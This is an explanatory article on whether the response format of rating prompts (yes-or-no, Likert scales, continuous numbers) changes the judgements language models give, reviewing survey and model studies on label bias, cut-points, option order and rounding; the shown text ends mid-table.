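# Continuous and Discrete Rating Prompts for Language Models: Does the Response Format Change the Measured Judgement?

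## What are continuous and discrete rating prompts, and how does a language model answer them?

A rating prompt asks a language model to judge something (a comment, an essay, a political statement, one of the model's own answers) and to give the judgement in a set form. Researchers use such prompts to label large collections of text, to grade the output of other models, and to measure what opinions a model expresses. The form differs between studies. For a mildly rude comment under a news article, such as "Did you even read the report before writing this?", a researcher could ask a model "Is this comment toxic? Yes or no", "Rate the toxicity of this comment from 1 to 5", or "Give the toxicity of this comment as a number from 0 to 1". The model might answer "No", "2" and "0.3". These answers are roughly consistent, but nothing in the way a model works guarantees that they will be, and the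 same model might answer "No" and "0.6" for the next comment. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) points out that some published studies have models score toxicity from 0 to 1 while others use 1 to 5, so the results are comparable only if the two scales measure the same judgement.

The response format is the kind of answer a prompt allows. A discrete prompt asks for one of a few listed options. The options may be unordered (A or B) or form a Likert scale, a short ordered scale that usually has 4 to 7 points, often with a verbal label for each. A yes-or-no question with no neutral answer is a forced choice. A continuous prompt asks for a number in a range, either any real number or an integer on a fine scale such as 0 to 100. Usage of these terms varies, so the exact scale is more informative than its name. Jo and colleagues, for instance, reserve "continuous" for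 prompts that accept any real number and class every integer-only scale as ordinal, even one with 21 points.

"Continuous" is also ambiguous because people apply it to the quantity being judged, the scale offered, and the number a researcher computes at the end, and one of these can be continuous while another is discrete. Toxicity comes in degrees even if the question about it is yes-or-no. A researcher can also turn discrete answers into a fraction by averaging them, as in the toxicity data that Jo and colleagues use. Up to ten people marked each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", and the comment's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of them who chose either of the two toxic labels. A score of 0.3 there means that three in ten people chose a toxic label, whereas a model's "0.3" in answer to the third prompt above would mean roughly that the comment is 30 per cent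 toxic.

### How a model produces a rating

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a token probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. A setting called temperature affects this choice. In Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints*, a description of a programming interface for language models, temperature ranges from 0 to 2, and higher values make the output more random. If p(i) is the probability of token i at temperature 1, the software picks that token at temperature T with a probability proportional to p(i) raised to the power 1/T.

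In an invented example, a model reads the rude comment and the 1-to-5 prompt and gives "2" a probability of 0.55, "3" a probability of 0.35, and "1" and "4" a probability of 0.05 each. At temperature 1, it answers "2" in a little over half of all runs. At temperature 0.5, the share of "2" rises to about 0.70 and that of "3" falls to about 0.28. At temperature 0, which by convention means always taking the most likely token, every run gives "2", and the researcher never learns that "3" was also fairly likely. The expected score, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their token probabilities, would keep that information. Here it is 2.4. The yes-or-no prompt loses even more information, because a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and one that gives it 0.02 both answer "No" at temperature 0.

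A model also generates a "continuous" answer token by token. To answer "0.35", it writes "0", then a point, then the digits, which take one token or two depending on the model. The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each conditional on what came before. The model can in principle write any decimal, but in practice models keep to a few numbers, which is known as bunching. A prompt that offers a continuous scale may therefore get only a few distinct answers. Surveys of people can have a similar limit. An online textbook from Boise State University describes a slider from 0 to 10 that looks continuous but snaps to a grid, so it records only 11 different values.

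Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a rating. The probabilities at the final step then depend on that reasoning, which the software also samples token by token, so "2" may be nearly certain in one run and "3" in the next. A comparison of formats therefore needs a repeat baseline, which is the rate at which answers change when the same prompt runs again. If a model changes 10 per cent of its answers between identical runs, a change of 11 per cent between two formats is not good evidence that the format had an effect.

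Since autumn 2026, developers have also been able to get a rating without any generated text. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) describes a new class of language models that take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev. OpenAI followed with a service for "questions with bounded answers", which it opened to all developers on 22 October (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). The service handles yes-or-no questions, choices and scores. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it whether a picture of pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0, where an ordinary chatbot would have written "No" (Willison, *Release*, 2026).

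A discrete question can therefore return a continuous number, but that number measures how likely the model is to give a label, not how strongly the label applies. A model could give "toxic" a probability of 0.99 for a comment that it would also rate as only slightly toxic. Users also don't always know where the number comes from, since OpenAI does not document how its service computes the probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues note.

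### Putting different scales on a common footing

To compare a 2 on one scale with a 0.3 on another, researchers rescale both to run from 0 to 1. If r is the rating, a the lowest value the scale allows and b the highest, the normalised score z is

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

| Scale | Answer | Calculation | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2 | (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) | 0.25 |
| −2 to +2 | −1 | (−1 + 2) / (2 + 2) | 0.25 |
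| 0 to 100 | 30 | (30 − 0) / (100 − 0) | 0.30 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3 | (0.3 − 0) / (1 − 0) | 0.30 |

The subtraction is needed because the scale starts at 1, not 0. Dividing the 2 by 5 would give 0.4, well above the comment's correct position.

Rescaling cannot restore detail lost by rating on a coarse scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the only possible normalised scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If a model's underlying judgement were 0.35, the nearest available answer would be 2, and the normalised score would be 0.10 too low. Rounding alone can shift a score by at most half a step, which is 0.005 on a scale of integers from 0 to 100, 0.125 on a 5-point scale, 0.25 on a 3-point scale, and 0.5 for yes or no coded as 1 and 0. We should therefore expect small differences between a coarse and a fine scale even from a perfectly consistent judge.

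Anyone who uses the formula also assumes that the steps are equal, so that going from 1 to 2 adds as much toxicity as going from 4 to 5. This is doubtful with verbal labels. The distance from "not toxic" to "slightly toxic" may well be greater than that from "very toxic" to "extremely toxic", and Jo and colleagues treat Likert scales as ordinal because nothing ensures equal distances. If the steps are unequal, rescaling preserves the ranking of comments, but averages and differences do not mean much. Another assumption is that the endpoints mean the same thing on both scales, since a top score for "very toxic" and a top score for "as toxic as any comment could be" both become 1.0. Survey researchers have shown that this assumption can fail even when the verbal labels are identical.

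### What survey researchers found in people

In 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults to rate how successful they had been in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some saw the points numbered from 0 to 10, others from −5 to +5. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports that 34 per cent of the first group chose a value from 0 to 5, but only 13 per cent of the second group chose one from −5 to 0, the same part of the scale. The average normalised score was 0.64 in the first group and 0.73 in the second.

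Schwarz and colleagues proposed that the shift occurs because the numbers change what the words mean. People read "not at all successful" as the absence of success when it is next to a 0, but as failure when it is next to a −5. They doubted that the shift came mainly from a dislike of giving oneself a negative number, since students who rated their parents' success showed the same shift as students who rated their own. In a further experiment, 22 students saw another person's answer to a question about satisfaction with health, either a 1 on the scale from 0 to 10 or a −4 on the scale from −5 to +5. Both answers normalise to 0.1. The students who saw the −4 guessed that the person had gone to the doctor 2.2 times in the past month, while those who saw the 1 guessed 1.0. The sample is tiny, but the students were judging someone else and so had no reason to flatter themselves. Negative numbers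 matter for language models too, especially when the quantity being rated, such as toxicity, has no natural opposite.

*Continuous and binary sets of responses differ in the field* (Rivera-Garrido, Ramos-Sosa and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in Honduras that is the closest comparison to the rude-comment example. The researchers asked adults in 360 households to answer 30 questions about menstruation and reproductive rights. They randomly assigned each household either to answer yes or no or to move a slider between 0 ("completely sure it will not happen") and 10 ("completely sure it will happen"). They counted slider answers above 5 as yes and those below 5 as no, and split answers of exactly 5 at random. People with the yes-or-no version gave about 2.3 more yes answers out of 30, an increase of 13 per cent. (In places the paper mistakenly describes this as 2.3 times as many.)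 Only 10 questions showed a significant difference, all with more yes answers in the yes-or-no version, and 7 of those 10 contained a negative word such as "not".

One possible explanation is acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Another is that the researchers split the slider at the wrong point. By splitting it at 5, they assumed that people switch from no to yes at the exact middle of the scale, but someone whose certainty is 4 may still say yes when the only options are yes and no. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and Rivera-Garrido and colleagues say that they cannot tell which format is more accurate without knowing the true answers.

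*Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) reports more reassuring results for text quality. People judged computer-generated weather forecasts and image descriptions. Some used a 7-point scale with a label for every point, and others placed a pointer on an unmarked line, which the software converted to a score from 0 to 100. The text generators' average scores correlated at 0.94 or higher between the two scales, and the raters much preferred the line. But a correlation between averages doesn't detect a shift that raises all scores alike, and averaging hides the variation in single ratings, which were far less consistent. When the same people rated the same texts again on the same scale, their individual scores correlated at only 0.59 to 0.70. The ranking of the generators also differed between the scales for the readability of weather forecasts,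 where the rank correlation was 0.71.

Together, these experiments suggest that changing the scale people use has little effect on how average ratings of one well-understood quality compare, but a larger effect on the level of the scores and the number of people who say yes. Jo and colleagues reviewed the survey literature and found that neither continuous nor ordinal scales were consistently more reliable or valid.

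### Layout, labels and the order of options

Language models also react to formatting changes that leave the question and the scale the same. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only details such as spacing, separators and capital letters, and the accuracy of some models moved by up to 76 percentage points, as reported in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only one character. They placed a few worked examples before each question of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and tried 30 different characters as the separator between the examples. Scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 79 per cent with "@" and 33 per cent with "?", but it averaged 69 per cent across all 30, so most separators lowered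 its score much less than the worst one did.

Those models date from 2024, and the stronger models have since become much less sensitive to layout. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, padded the prompts of six multiple-choice tests with stray spaces, quotation marks and line breaks. The most harmful padding lowered scores by an average of 0.8 points for GPT-5 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 21.6 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Typing errors and broken words had a larger effect on the two commercial models, lowering their scores by 9.3 and 6.5 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of these drops may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

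Accuracy can also hide inconsistency, because a model can change many individual answers and still get the same number right. Questions of opinion have no right answer to keep a model's responses stable. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four families of open models gave their most common answer across several versions of a question. When the layout changed, agreement was 87 per cent on factual questions and 74 per cent on questions about values and politics. Paraphrasing had less effect, with agreement of 94 and 89 per cent. The paper reports 49 and 33 per cent when the options were reordered, but such low agreement, even on factual questions, suggests that it compared the letters chosen, A to D, rather than the content of the options. If so, a model that always chose the same content would look inconsistent.

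Zhang and colleagues provide firmer evidence on option order, from current models. They asked models to classify rows of data, check claims against tables and spot anomalies, then repeated each request with the options in reverse order. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the model behind OpenAI's new service, always gave the same decision when the request was identical. Reversing the options, however, changed 23 per cent of its classifications, 12 per cent of its verdicts on claims and 22 per cent of its decisions about anomalies. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the changed decisions moved to whichever option now came first. Classifications changed less often when the model was confident, but 14 per cent of those to which it had given a probability of at least 0.8 still changed.

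A preference for a position in the list is easy to confuse with label bias, which is a preference for an answer word or symbol regardless of what it stands for. Zhang and colleagues tested for both by reordering and renaming the options. Renaming changed 8 to 17 per cent of GPT-6 Luna Decisions' answers. Jev and two open decision models, Clef and Kev-27B, changed only 2 to 8 per cent of their classifications under either treatment, although Clef was steady partly because code sorts the options before they reach the model. Kev-27B was trained from Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model that was much less steady, so the additional training probably made the difference. When the researchers recast the classification as a yes-or-no question, Qwen3.8-27B lost 14 points on a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, while the three decision models lost at most 2.

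## Does a model say yes as often as its ratings suggest?

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) reports that, on average, five models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3) said yes less often than their ratings implied. For example, a model that rates its support for a statement at 7 out of 10 should presumably answer "Yes" when asked whether it supports the statement. The people Rivera-Garrido and colleagues surveyed in Honduras did the opposite, saying yes more often than their slider positions implied.

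### Value statements and headlines

The first experiment used 210 statements about values, some controversial ("Abortion should be a legal option") and some less so ("Thanksgiving should be moved to a different date"). Each prompt gave the model a profile of a survey respondent, with details such as age, sex, education and political views, and told it to answer as that respondent. The profiles came from a set based on the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. Models usually answered each statement as about 30 respondents, although cost limited some models to as few as 8. Lu and colleagues used the same profiles in every condition and set the temperature to 0 to keep random variation low.

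Lu and colleagues had the models rate each statement from 0 ("completely oppose") to 10 ("completely support") in one condition, and answer "Yes" for support or "No" for opposition in another. To compare the two, they split the ratings at 5, as in the Honduran study. With this split, 74.5 per cent of the ratings counted as support, compared with only 60.7 per cent of the yes-or-no answers.

A bias against the word "Yes" could explain that difference, so Lu and colleagues also ran the binary question with digits. Support was 65.7 per cent when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7 per cent when they swapped the digits. The average, 62.2 per cent, is still about 12 points below the ratings. Llama with the swapped digits was the only exception to the pattern.

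The second experiment used 213 news headlines that eight people had already rated for sentiment from 1 to 7. The models rated them from 1 ("very negative") to 6 ("very positive"). Lu and colleagues call this format continuous, but it is a Likert scale with no middle value, so every rating falls on the positive or negative side. For the binary version, they used the letters K and L, which have no obvious association with good or bad. K meant positive in half of the trials, and L did in the other half. One further condition used the question "Is this headline positive?", where "Yes" meant positive, and another used "Is this headline negative?", where "No" meant positive.

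| Task | Answer format | Share supportive or positive | Difference from ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value statements | 0 to 10, split at 5 | 74.5% | – |
| Value statements | "Yes" means support | 60.7% | −13.8 |
| Value statements | 1 means support | 65.7% | −8.8 |
| Value statements | 0 means support | 58.7% | −15.8 |
| Headlines | 1 to 6, split at 3.5 | 39.9% | – |
| Headlines | K or L | 24.6% | −15.3 |
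| Headlines | "Yes" means positive | 23.2% | −16.7 |
| Headlines | "No" means positive | 59.3% | +19.4 |

The models differed widely on the headlines. With K and L, the average drop was 15.3 points with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so the average describes some of the five models poorly. The yes-or-no results for value statements varied less, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

### The cut-point model

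A judge's cut-point is the rating at which it switches from no to yes, and it need not be the midpoint of the scale. A model that rates a statement 6 out of 10 and then answers "No" is consistent if its cut-point is 7. Similarly, a person who gives a restaurant 6 out of 10 may well say they wouldn't recommend it.

Suppose that a model with a cut-point of 7 rates ten statements 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Seven of the ratings are above 5, so a researcher who splits the scale in the middle expects seven yes answers. The model gives four. Its measured support falls from 70 to 40 per cent, although its judgements of the statements are the same. Without the three statements rated 6, support would have been the same in both formats. The size of the drop therefore depends on how many statements fall between the midpoint and the cut-point, so we can't correct the results of other studies by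 applying the 13.8 points that Lu and colleagues found.

Real judges are less abrupt than this, and a common way to allow for that is a logistic curve. If r is the rating, c the cut-point and s the width of the transition from no to yes, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − c) / s))

With c = 7 and s = 0.5, the model answers yes to 12 per cent of the statements it rates 6, half of those it rates 7, and 88 per cent of those it rates 8. A larger s makes the answers less predictable around the cut-point.

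Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers report faint signals, makes a similar distinction. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to the question of when language models act. It calls the cut-point the criterion and separates it from sensitivity, which is how well the judge tells the two kinds of case apart. If H is the share of yes answers when yes is correct, F the share when it is wrong, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

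sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A model that says yes to 60 per cent of toxic comments and 10 per cent of harmless ones has a sensitivity of 1.53 and a criterion of 0.51, which means that it tends to say no. A model that says yes to 90 per cent of toxic comments and 40 per cent of harmless ones has the same sensitivity but a criterion of −0.51. The two models are equally good at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, although the second says yes far more often.

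The criterion also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers pushed small open models towards one answer, for example by stating how common each answer was. In the 14 comparisons where the models had room to move in both directions, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity did so only 3 times. The effect was less specific to the criterion across all 72 comparisons, where sensitivity changed reliably in 28.

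A model may not apply the threshold stated in its prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), small open models were given the probability that an answer was correct and a threshold to apply, and had to give or withhold the answer. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the threshold that two of the model families applied rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and in a third family it fell.

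A yes-or-no answer also depends on a threshold in token probability. At temperature 0, the model answers "Yes" when "Yes" has more than half of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) tested models on medical images and found that this default threshold of 0.5 was often not the best one. A different threshold, chosen on separate images, recovered distinctions that the plain answers had hidden.

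### What the regression estimates

Lu and colleagues fitted a version of the cut-point model to their own data. For the value statements, the log-odds of a supportive binary answer are

log-odds of support = β × r + θ + label terms

where r is the model's average rating of the statement, measured from the midpoint in standard deviations. The slope β shows how closely the binary answers follow the ratings. The intercept θ gives the log-odds of support for a statement rated exactly at the midpoint. A judge whose cut-point is in the middle has a θ of 0, and in general the cut-point is −θ/β standard deviations above the midpoint.

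The estimate of θ for the five models as a group was −1.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.74 to −0.36. At that estimate, a statement at the midpoint has a 27 per cent chance of support, compared with 50 per cent if the cut-point were central. The label terms allow for a preference for the digit 1 and for a difference between words and digits. Neither term was distinguishable from zero, but the intervals were wide (−0.46 to 0.98 for the digit), so a moderate label effect is still possible.

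For the headlines, Lu and colleagues could use people's ratings in place of the models' own. Every model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 or higher, and the models' ratings as a group showed no systematic bias (estimate −0.11, interval −0.87 to 0.64). The binary answers were biased towards negative judgements (estimate −0.89), though the interval only just excludes zero (−1.74 to −0.02). The two estimates are in different units, so their sizes are not comparable.

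This result seems to favour the ratings, which may well be the better choice for headline sentiment, but the human reference also consisted of ratings. If the eight people had been asked to sort the headlines into positive and negative, they too might have called a headline they rated slightly above neutral "negative". The regression shows only that the models' binary answers switch at a different point from the midpoint of the human scale. The value statements had no human reference, so the ratings could just as well be too favourable as the yes-or-no answers too negative.

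### Which explanations fit the controls?

Label bias cannot explain the whole drop. In the first experiment, support also fell when the answers were digits, whichever digit meant support. In the second, positive answers fell when the labels were K and L. Each letter meant positive half of the time, so a preference for one letter would largely have cancelled out.

The words still mattered for the headlines. Lu and colleagues estimate a clear preference for "No", but it appeared mainly in one of the two wordings. The share of positive judgements rose by almost 35 points when "No" meant positive, but was almost the same as with the letters K and L when "No" meant negative (23.2 against 24.6 per cent). A simple preference for the word "No" should have moved the share away from the K and L result in both wordings.

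Neutral headlines could account for this. A headline that only reports a fact is neither positive nor negative, so "No" is a reasonable answer to both questions, even though the prompt defined "No" as the opposite sentiment. The models said yes for 23.2 per cent of headlines when asked if they were positive, and for 40.7 per cent when asked if they were negative. If they never said yes to both questions about the same headline, they said no to both for 36 per cent of headlines. They would then have put nearly all of these headlines on the negative side when answering with K and L, and about half of them when giving ratings. On this reading, much of the apparent tendency to answer "No" arises because the models say yes only when a headline is clearly positive or clearly negative.

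Random variation may also contribute, because Lu and colleagues do not report how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. If the binary answers were noisier than the ratings, their share of positive judgements would move towards 50 per cent, which could explain part of the fall from 74.5 to 60.7 per cent in the first experiment. It could not explain the second experiment, where the share fell from 39.9 per cent, further away from 50.

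The format might also change the judgement itself. For instance, a yes-or-no question about abortion could lead a model to portray its assigned respondent as more opinionated. Lu and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation and write of a "deeper inconsistency" in how models interpret the two formats, but their data cannot establish it. If a model's judgement of every statement falls by 2 points and its cut-point is 5, it gives the same answers as a model with unchanged judgements and a cut-point of 7. A change in judgement would be detectable only if it affected some statements more than others and so changed their ranking, but the ratings and binary answers were broadly correlated across statements.

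Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of eight open models, the numbers each model computes internally, as they judged value statements. Each model judged the statements once by choosing between A (support) and B (oppose) and once by rating from 0 to 9. For each format, the researchers found the direction in which the activations varied most. In the layer where the two directions matched best, they correlated at 0.76 in Qwen2.5-14B and above 0.70 in all eight models. When the researchers shifted Qwen's activations along the direction from the A-or-B choices, its ratings also changed.

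The two formats are therefore unlikely to draw on unrelated judgements. But a model's judgement could still be lower on a shared internal scale when it has to choose than when it can give a number. A high cut-point and a uniform shift in judgement both remain possible for the value statements. In either case, a researcher who splits the ratings at the midpoint will predict too many yes answers, so the distinction matters little in practice.

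### The pull of the word "No"

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of the word "No" by comparing two discrete formats. They tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions, posed either as yes-or-no questions or as a choice between two statements with the same content. For each format, they measured how much more accurate a model was when the correct answer was negative than when it was positive. This gap was larger for yes-or-no questions, so the models gave negative answers more readily when they could write "No". Printing the options as "(A) Yes (B) No", so that the model could answer with a letter, reduced the bias in most cases for every model except Mistral.

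The bias was strongest where the models lacked the relevant knowledge. Song and colleagues sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer. Among those it did not know, the bias was towards "No" in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. When they added the option "Unanswerable", GPT-4o chose it for 62 per cent of the unknown questions it had wrongly answered "No", but for only 44 per cent of those it had wrongly answered "Yes". "No" seems to serve partly as an answer for undecided cases, as it may have done for neutral headlines.

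In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) had five models classify legal texts, first by choosing between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void", and then by answering yes or no. In English, the models gave the answer equivalent to the second option 31 to 203 per cent more often when it was worded as "No". Braun also asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "No" means "Valid", and concluded that models favour "No" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

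The counts for the "disagree" question do not support that conclusion. Braun compared the number of "No" answers with the number of times the models had chosen the second option, but "No" now stood for the first. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral format and only 1,476 times when "No" stood for it. The other four models also chose it less often. An attraction to the word "No" should have raised these counts. The models may have been less likely to accept the first option in any yes-or-no form, or the neutral question may have favoured it because it came first.

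Other researchers have found that the direction of the bias varies. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open models on world knowledge and found biases that were common, highly variable and unlike those of people. In *RBCorr* (2026), they also found that response biases were common in 12 open models, this time on multiple-choice questions as well. Researchers have argued over a bias towards "yes" in tests of grammar. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with 490 people on moral dilemmas and found that the models, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no", while the people did not. Lu and colleagues, however, found a preference for "No" in models including GPT-4o. Cheung told 404 Media that the bias was surprising because people don't show it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder suggest that companies may introduce it when they fine-tune models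 to behave well.

### Tests on newer models

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the 2025 reasoning model o4-mini to judge the proposition "Business model A is better than business model B". Each model answered 20 times in each of three formats: yes or no, a 5-point scale, and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always said "No", but its answers on both scales leaned towards yes. The answers from o4-mini were fairly consistent.

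GPT-4o-mini's answers are consistent with a high cut-point, but label bias would explain them equally well, since the demonstration had no reversed or neutral labels. The demonstration was also very small. All 180 answers concern the same two business descriptions, so the repetitions show only how much each model varies on that one comparison. Camuffo and colleagues also report low agreement between the formats on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa is a poor fit here because it requires pairs of answers about different items, and there is no reason to pair the third yes-or-no answer with the third rating. Kappa can also be close to zero when a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

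*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is a much larger study of models from 2025 and 2026. Huang collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most of them with several settings for how much they reason. Each dilemma is a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. Huang had the models rate both actions from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with varied wording, and then asked yes-or-no questions about whether they approved or opposed. A consistent model that answers "Yes" to "Do you approve?" answers "No" to "Do you oppose?"

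Some models failed this test badly. When "yes" was printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning chose to break the rule 91 percentage points less often if "Yes" stood for that choice than if "No" did. After reversing the order of the options, Huang attributed 70 of those points to the word and 21 to its position. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the total difference was 74 points in the same direction. Huang could not decode all the answers from these two models, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. When letters replaced the words, neither model clearly preferred the affirmative or the negative answer, which makes this a much purer case of label bias than any in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

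GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the yes-or-no questions, with a difference of only 8 points. When the answers were labelled A and B, however, it favoured whichever letter meant yes by 42 points, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The result held with other pairs of labels. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar but weaker tendency, of 26 to 32 points. In the cut-point model, these newer models say yes too readily to both questions, whereas the 2024 models did not say it readily enough. Huang warns against reading this as a wish to please the user, since the prompts express no view that a model could agree with.

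Huang also fitted a logistic curve like the one above, in which the wording of the question moves the cut-point. The bias was concentrated in dilemmas where a model rated the two courses similarly, and it disappeared where the model clearly preferred one. Almost any model would therefore look unbiased on a test made up of easy dilemmas. Among the configurations with little apparent bias, the result was well supported for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, because its ratings were close in 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. Gemini 3 Flash had close ratings in only three, and the fit suggested that two large biases, towards "no" and towards the option printed first, were cancelling each other out.

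Reasoning reduced the largest biases. The 91-point difference for Sonnet 4.5 shrank by 70 points, and the biases of Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 shrank by about 30 points each. By contrast, Song and colleagues found that prompting older models to reason step by step usually strengthened their preference for "No". The newer models improved unevenly. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position, but the effect of the word persisted.

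## How far do scores move when only the scale changes?

A yes-or-no question differs from a rating in its wording and answer labels as well as in the number of possible answers. Jo and colleagues avoided most of these differences by always asking for a number and changing only the scale. Their 16 scales combine two formats (discrete, which allows only integers, or continuous, which allows any number in the range), four lengths (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and two kinds of numbering (signed, with 0 in the middle, or unsigned). The unsigned 5-point scale runs from 1 to 5, and the signed one from −2 to +2. Continuous scales have the same endpoints as the matching discrete ones, so "5-point" describes only their range.

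Five models scored sentences from American news for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment, and online comments for toxicity. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Each scored every text on every scale, once with a short prompt and once with a detailed rubric. Jo and colleagues then compared the 40 pairs of scales that differ in a single element, which is format in 8 pairs, sign in 8 and range in 24. With three tasks, five models and two prompts, this gives 1,200 comparisons.

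### Two measures of change

Both measures use normalised scores. If zᵢ(A) and zᵢ(B) are the scores of text i on scales A and B, and n is the number of texts, then

mean change = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, so increases and decreases do not cancel. The other measure divides the normalised range into a low, a middle and a high category, with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3:

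share recategorised = (1/n) × (number of texts in different categories on A and B)

Jo and colleagues call these numerical and semantic sensitivity. "Semantic" is rather a strong word for the second measure, because a text that moves from 0.66 to 0.67 changes category although its score has hardly changed, while one that moves from 0.70 to 1.00 stays in the same category. The share of texts that change category is still useful, because many researchers turn ratings into categories before they analyse them.

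| Element changed | Example | Mean change | Texts recategorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | integers from 1 to 5, or any number from 1 to 5 | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 5 points, or 21 points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 1 to 5, or −2 to +2 | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The choice between continuous and integer scales therefore mattered about as much as the other two choices. A mean change of 0.098 is roughly 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

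These averages hide large differences between tasks. Depending on which element was changed, 29 to 40 per cent of the comments moved to another toxicity category, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of the news sentences and 8 to 10 per cent of the film reviews. Film reviews are probably stable because most are plainly favourable or unfavourable. The models put only 8 to 27 per cent of them in the middle category, so few scores would have been close to a boundary.

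### How much of the change is rounding?

Even a consistent model has to round its scores by up to half a step on an integer scale. With k points, one step is h = 1/(k − 1) in normalised scores. If the unrounded scores are spread evenly, so are the rounding errors, and their average size is h/4. *Round-Off Error Variance*, an appendix to an online book on signal processing, also assumes evenly spread errors.

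On a 3-point scale, the gap h between adjacent points is 0.5, and rounding would move a score by 0.125 on average. On a 21-point scale, h is 0.05 and the average move would be 0.0125. Switching between continuous and integer scales moved scores by 0.146 at 3 points and by 0.078 at 21 points. Rounding could therefore account for most of the change on the coarsest scale, but only about a sixth of it on the finest.

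The assumption that scores are evenly spread is doubtful, since models tend to bunch their answers on the midpoint and on whole numbers. If every unrounded score were 0, 0.5 or 1, rounding to a 3-point scale would change nothing. If every score were 0.25 or 0.75, rounding would move each one by 0.25, which is more than the observed change. Rounding alone could therefore explain the 3-point result. On the 21-point scale, rounding to the nearest point moves a score by at most 0.025, however the scores are spread, so at least 0.053 of the average change must have another source.

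Subtracting the average change caused by rounding from the observed change leaves 0.021 at 3 points and 0.066 at 21 points. Coarse rounding hides small shifts, so this difference does not mean that the format affects judgements three times as much on the finer scale. On a 3-point scale, for example, 0.55 and 0.63 both round to 0.5. The table shows how much rounding can hide, assuming that the original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the switch to integers moves every judgement by 0.08 before rounding, half of them up and half down.

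| Points | Mean change, rounding only | Mean change, rounding and a shift of 0.08 | Observed mean change | Recategorised, rounding only | Recategorised, rounding and a shift of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.146 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.088 | 0.084 (average for 5 and 11 points) | 8.3% | 16.0% |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.084 (average for 5 and 11 points) | 3.3% | 16.0% |
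| 21 | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 1.7% | 16.0% |

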